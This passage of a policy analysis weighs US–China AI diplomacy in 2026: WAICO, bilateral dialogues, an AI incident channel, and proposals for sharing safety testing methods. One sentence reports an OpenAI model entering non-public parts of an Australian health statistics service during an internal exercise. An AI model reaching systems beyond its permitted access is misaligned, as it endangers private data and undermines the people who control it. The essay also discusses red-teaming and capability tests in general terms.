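American withdrawal is another possible explanation for Li's proposal. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that Washington's retreat from international rule-making created an opening, and that Beijing will probably use WAICO to agree positions with other countries before taking them to the UN. Browne (2026), in *Xi's bid to remake global governance*, counts 31 UN bodies that the Trump administration has left since the president's last speech at the UN. Most of those exits came too late to explain Li's proposal, though they may have helped China recruit members. Veronika Blablová, one of the experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI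 Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), sees WAICO mostly as an umbrella for projects that China already ran with individual countries.

The evidence does not show that China founded WAICO because it was excluded from the network, and membership would probably not have stopped it. China founded WAICO even though it had attended every AI summit and UN debate. Exclusion did give Beijing a talking point. At the UN in 2025, China warned that AI governance could become "a game of the club of wealthy nations".

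It is also unclear whether WAICO does the West much harm. The briefing by Tanner and colleagues describes a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for AI governance. It also summarizes a closed discussion in July 2026, where speakers called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The speakers are anonymous, and their views are not a Brookings position. Several also worried that WAICO and Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips and minerals, would together split the debate into two camps. Kazakhstan has joined both, so at least one government does not think it has to choose between them.

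Serbia's signature makes WAICO harder to dismiss. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that having a European founding member should be a "wake-up call". Basu had written in May that developing countries were not backing China's proposed institutions, but two months later 29 governments joined WAICO. That is far fewer than the 80 countries and UN entities in a UN group on AI capacity-building that China co-chairs, but joining that group commits a government to less.

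A less noticed Chinese project may show the drawbacks of excluding China more clearly than WAICO, which so far hardly overlaps with the network's work. In July 2026, at a UN-backed summit in Geneva, CAICT, a member of CnAISDA, launched an initiative on evaluating foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind most AI products. It invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. The network was completing its own guide to evaluation at about the same time, so the two efforts overlap. If the two groups settle on different methods, Chinese and British safety results may be hard to compare, and developers may have to test the same model twice. CAICT might have launched the initiative even if China had belonged to the network.

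## Whether direct US–China talks serve Western interests

American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire says more bluntly that the Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. McGuire led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

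Accounts differ on what the Americans had come to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander say it was military uses of AI. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says it was the most extreme risks from AI. McGuire, who was well placed to know, writes of "areas of greatest shared risk", which fits Singer's version better. Several analysts now recommend a narrow technical exchange about extreme risks. If Singer is right, Washington has already tried something close to that without success, though perhaps only because the wrong people attended.

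The Geneva dialogue may have achieved something. Later in 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from Concordia's newsletter, treats this as a product of the dialogue. Jacob Stokes and Remler attribute it to "a year of grinding diplomacy" in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), and the Geneva meeting can only have been one part of that.

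### One meeting and an alert channel

After Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. According to Concordia's newsletter, he thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

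On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that Chinese and US officials had held the two countries' first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry said the round also covered tariffs and new trade and investment councils, but it mentioned no result on AI. Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) reported that the officials discussed a channel for raising AI concerns.

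Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit to Washington that week, he and Trump agreed to create the channel for AI-related incidents and to hold another round of the dialogue in November. The two governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue".

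The channel is still mostly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it, which incidents would call for an alert, or what a government should do on receiving one. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, and neither government has said whether it would have to report such a case. The channel also runs only between Washington and Beijing, so a European government would depend on one of them to pass on a warning.

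It is unclear whether the November round took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a separate date for it. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said the next day they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Both reports describe a conversation between the leaders, not a meeting of experts.

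In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. The word "involved" is also weak, since an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets chosen by software is in some sense involved in all hundred strikes. The 2024 statement was more specific, leaving one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, to humans.

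### AI safety in parallel

The talks have produced no binding agreement, which is consistent with the approach Sheehan (2026) set out two months before the first meeting. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, he assumes that Washington and Beijing will each make the most important decisions at home, for their own security and regardless of what the other does, and he treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

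Talks can still help in two ways. If officials and experts exchange methods for finding and fixing dangerous abilities in AI models, models in both countries become safer, and an accident in one country is less likely to harm the other. Talks also show each government what precautions the other takes. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume it has sacrificed safety for speed, which gives them a reason to do the same.

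The talks do not require either side to trust the other's intentions. Sheehan wants each side to become more confident that the other understands the risks. The Americans need not believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger "very seriously", but he argues that a detailed discussion often makes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the danger and worked on safeguards. He admits that understanding a risk does not guarantee action.

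Asking technical questions in talks is a good way around the problem of judging China's sincerity, because technical understanding is harder to fake than good intentions. However, its usefulness depends on who attends. An American expert who questioned a Chinese diplomat in Geneva would have learned little about testing in Chinese laboratories, and trade officials may be no better informed.

Sheehan's argument about visibility is weaker. Seeing a rival's precautions is reassuring only if they are good. Many Chinese developers disclose little about safety, and an American official who learned how little some of them test might decide that the worst-case assumption was correct. Washington would be better off knowing this, but it might not race any less. The argument also conflicts somewhat with Sheehan's starting point that each government acts on safety whatever the other does. If that were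 true, a government's beliefs about the other's precautions would not matter. His case for visibility assumes that those beliefs affect decisions at home, which seems more realistic.

The exchange would benefit the United States as well as China. Sheehan thinks American officials could learn from China's system of registration, compulsory testing and technical standards without adopting its censorship. He also expects Chinese researchers to make some of the future advances in safety.

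### Sharing a technique, sharing a test

Sheehan gives the example of a technique that would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. His numbers are only illustrative, but McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and that models double in capability every four months. At that rate, a 2 per cent gain equals about three and a half days of progress, and ten such techniques would add about five weeks, still a small part of the US lead. Capability is not really a single quantity, though, and a 2 per cent gain would matter more if it were all in hacking ability.

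Wider use of the model could cancel the safety gain. If "25 per cent safer" means a quarter less risk each time someone uses the model, total risk would return to its original level if the developer responded by deploying it a third more widely. Americans also benefit only from a reduction in dangers that could reach them, while a rival gains the extra capability. The bargain is best for Americans when it reduces a danger such as help with a biological weapon, which could threaten them whichever country's model provided it.

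Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share safely. To find out whether a model can help someone design a new pathogen, testers need difficult questions, correct answers and some knowledge of where an attacker would get stuck. A developer who received this material could use it to screen a model before release, but could also train the model to score well on it. Asking whether safety gains more than capability makes little sense in this case, because the same material serves both.

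Sheehan acknowledges the "fine line" between testing for an ability and building it. Where details are too risky to share, he would discuss broader approaches to testing instead. Singer is more specific, saying neither side should explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data or share the specialist knowledge it feeds into them in fields such as biology. The two sides could still discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. Singer also wants the US government to consult AI companies, which know best what might give away secrets, while keeping their commercial interests in mind.

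Those limits would keep out most of the dangerous material, but they would also work against Sheehan's other aim. The less detail the two sides share, the harder it is for either to judge how much work the other has really done.

### What to put on the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's framework and apply it to three risks: hacking; help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test for and reduce these risks. Neither government would make concessions in return for action by the other.

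MacCarthy and Schonander would keep three matters out of the talks: export controls, Chinese access to American models, and any attempt to make China restrict its open models. The last exclusion limits what the talks could achieve because, as they acknowledge, developers struggle to keep safeguards in place on open models. Officials could discuss how to make safeguards last, but Washington could not press China to hold back a model that lacks lasting safeguards. They argue that Beijing would see such pressure as a disguised attempt to make China less competitive, and that it would contradict Washington's support for open models.

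Some Chinese experts want a similar exchange. Concordia's newsletter quotes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation. These experts do not speak for their government. Beijing and Washington held the first round inside the trade talks, a format that invites the bargaining over chips that MacCarthy and Schonander want to prevent.

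Stokes and Remler would start with military AI, which they call "the most tractable issue" because both governments want to avoid an unintended war, whereas distrust over COVID-19 and Chinese surveillance complicates talks about misuse. They suggest that specialists work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice, then extend the talks to conventional weapons. The two militaries might discuss, for example, what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with the other's.

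McGuire doubts that the nuclear statement can serve as a template because he thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military field in which both powers would willingly give up the advantages of AI. That is a good reason not to expect limits on other weapons, but Stokes and Remler mainly want ways to tell an accident from an attack, which would not require either side to give up a weapon. The Shenzhen understanding suggests Stokes and Remler were right that the leaders could agree on wording. Even a successful agreement would do little about a terrorist with a downloaded AI model or a company that loses control of one.

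In CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi are more concerned with how prepared Washington is. Writing the week after the May summit, they found little sign of progress on AI or chips. The US trade representative said the two sides had not discussed chip controls, and Washington had issued no statement to match Beijing's announcement of a dialogue. Williams and Badgi want American agencies to agree on clear national positions on AI leadership, export controls and cyber threats.

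American policy has been hard to follow. In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. In June 2026 his government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models and then lifted the controls on one of them, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. In November it tightened chip exports again. An American delegate would have struggled to explain where policy was heading. But Williams and Badgi do not make a settled policy a condition for any talks, and doing so would be a mistake, because officials can compare testing methods without knowing next year's rules on chips.

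### Talks under "maximum pressure"

McGuire agrees that a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon would threaten both countries, and that the two will eventually have to cooperate. He doubts that Beijing would cooperate in good faith now, because its leaders are more afraid of falling further behind the United States than of such an attack. He expects them to use safety talks to gain access to American technology, and to treat any limit on Chinese AI as arms control, which they have long resisted.

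He sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen export controls and hope that China behaves well, or wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. The third option, which he prefers, is "maximum pressure": closing the loopholes in export controls to widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24, while holding talks only on safety. He argues that if China's leaders saw no chance of catching up and feared what American models could do, they would want limits on both sides. He thinks they would also be more likely to keep to an agreement, since the US could use its superior AI to catch them cheating.

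McGuire's main evidence on China's approach to AI talks is the Geneva meeting, which all sides agree went badly. Singer draws a different lesson because he thinks China has since begun to take extreme risks seriously. He cites tests by the Shanghai AI Lab, whose results Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described as similar to his own company's. The tests show that at least one Chinese laboratory could hold a serious technical conversation. McGuire's suspicion remains reasonable, though, because they don't show whether Beijing would send its researchers and let them speak freely.

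The effect of pressure is harder to predict than McGuire allows. If the fear of falling behind leads Beijing to neglect safety, a wider American lead might at first make the neglect worse. The lead would help only once China's leaders gave up hope of catching up, and nobody knows how large it would have to be. McGuire's Cold War history also fits a different option better, since he credits the Cuban missile crisis, not an American lead, with the 1963 agreements on a hotline and nuclear testing.

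Recent events partly support his view that Washington can tighten controls and talk at the same time. It tightened chip export controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi discussed AI anyway. It had done the same shortly before Bletchley, and China still attended. Neither case shows that pressure wins concessions. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) also said the latest curbs could strain the US–China détente.

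Both McGuire and the advocates of engagement reject "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. McGuire objects that it would help China catch up. Sheehan objects that a government that works on safety only as a concession will do it badly, and says the Americans should walk away if such a deal is all Chinese officials want. Another reason to refuse is that China could keep the chips after abandoning its commitments.

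McGuire is more ambitious about agreements than MacCarthy and Schonander. They criticise him for treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits, but he places such a deal "down the road" and says that Trump should not seek one yet. For now, all three favour much the same meeting, with technical experts, a narrow safety agenda and no discussion of chips. They disagree about what the meeting should eventually lead to and how much depends on the size of the American lead.

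### Cheating, leaks and one-sided limits

In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to support the theft of trade secrets by hacking. Stokes and Remler cite that deal as an example of Beijing's poor record of compliance, which they consider a reason for vigilance but not for refusing to talk. That record is a serious objection to a treaty that limits AI, but much less of an objection to the exchange that Sheehan proposes, in which Beijing would make no commitments.

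The incident channel falls somewhere between the two. It is useful for reporting failures only if a government admits to an embarrassing one when it has most reason to hide it, and Beijing's record gives little confidence that it would. But the channel could still prevent a misunderstanding if the other government used it to ask questions. Xiao warns that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A denial from Beijing, even one that Washington only half believed, might give Washington time to check.

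Talks could leak technology, but China has other ways to get it. McGuire himself lists chip smuggling, rented computing power and distillation, which all offer a Chinese company more than a discussion of how to organise a red team. The risk comes mostly from discussing detailed tests of weapons-related abilities. Singer's limits address that risk, provided officials keep to them even when a meeting is going well and the other side asks for more.

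The last objection is that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China, because Washington would keep its word. Stokes and Remler reply that the United States already has principles for the military use of AI, which 54 other countries support, so its diplomats can promote those without accepting new limits. That reply covers only limits Washington has already chosen. Chinese experts worry about one-sided rules too. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, quoted in Concordia's newsletter, says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks the United States defines alone.

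For now, neither government seems likely to accept a limit that binds it more than the other. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
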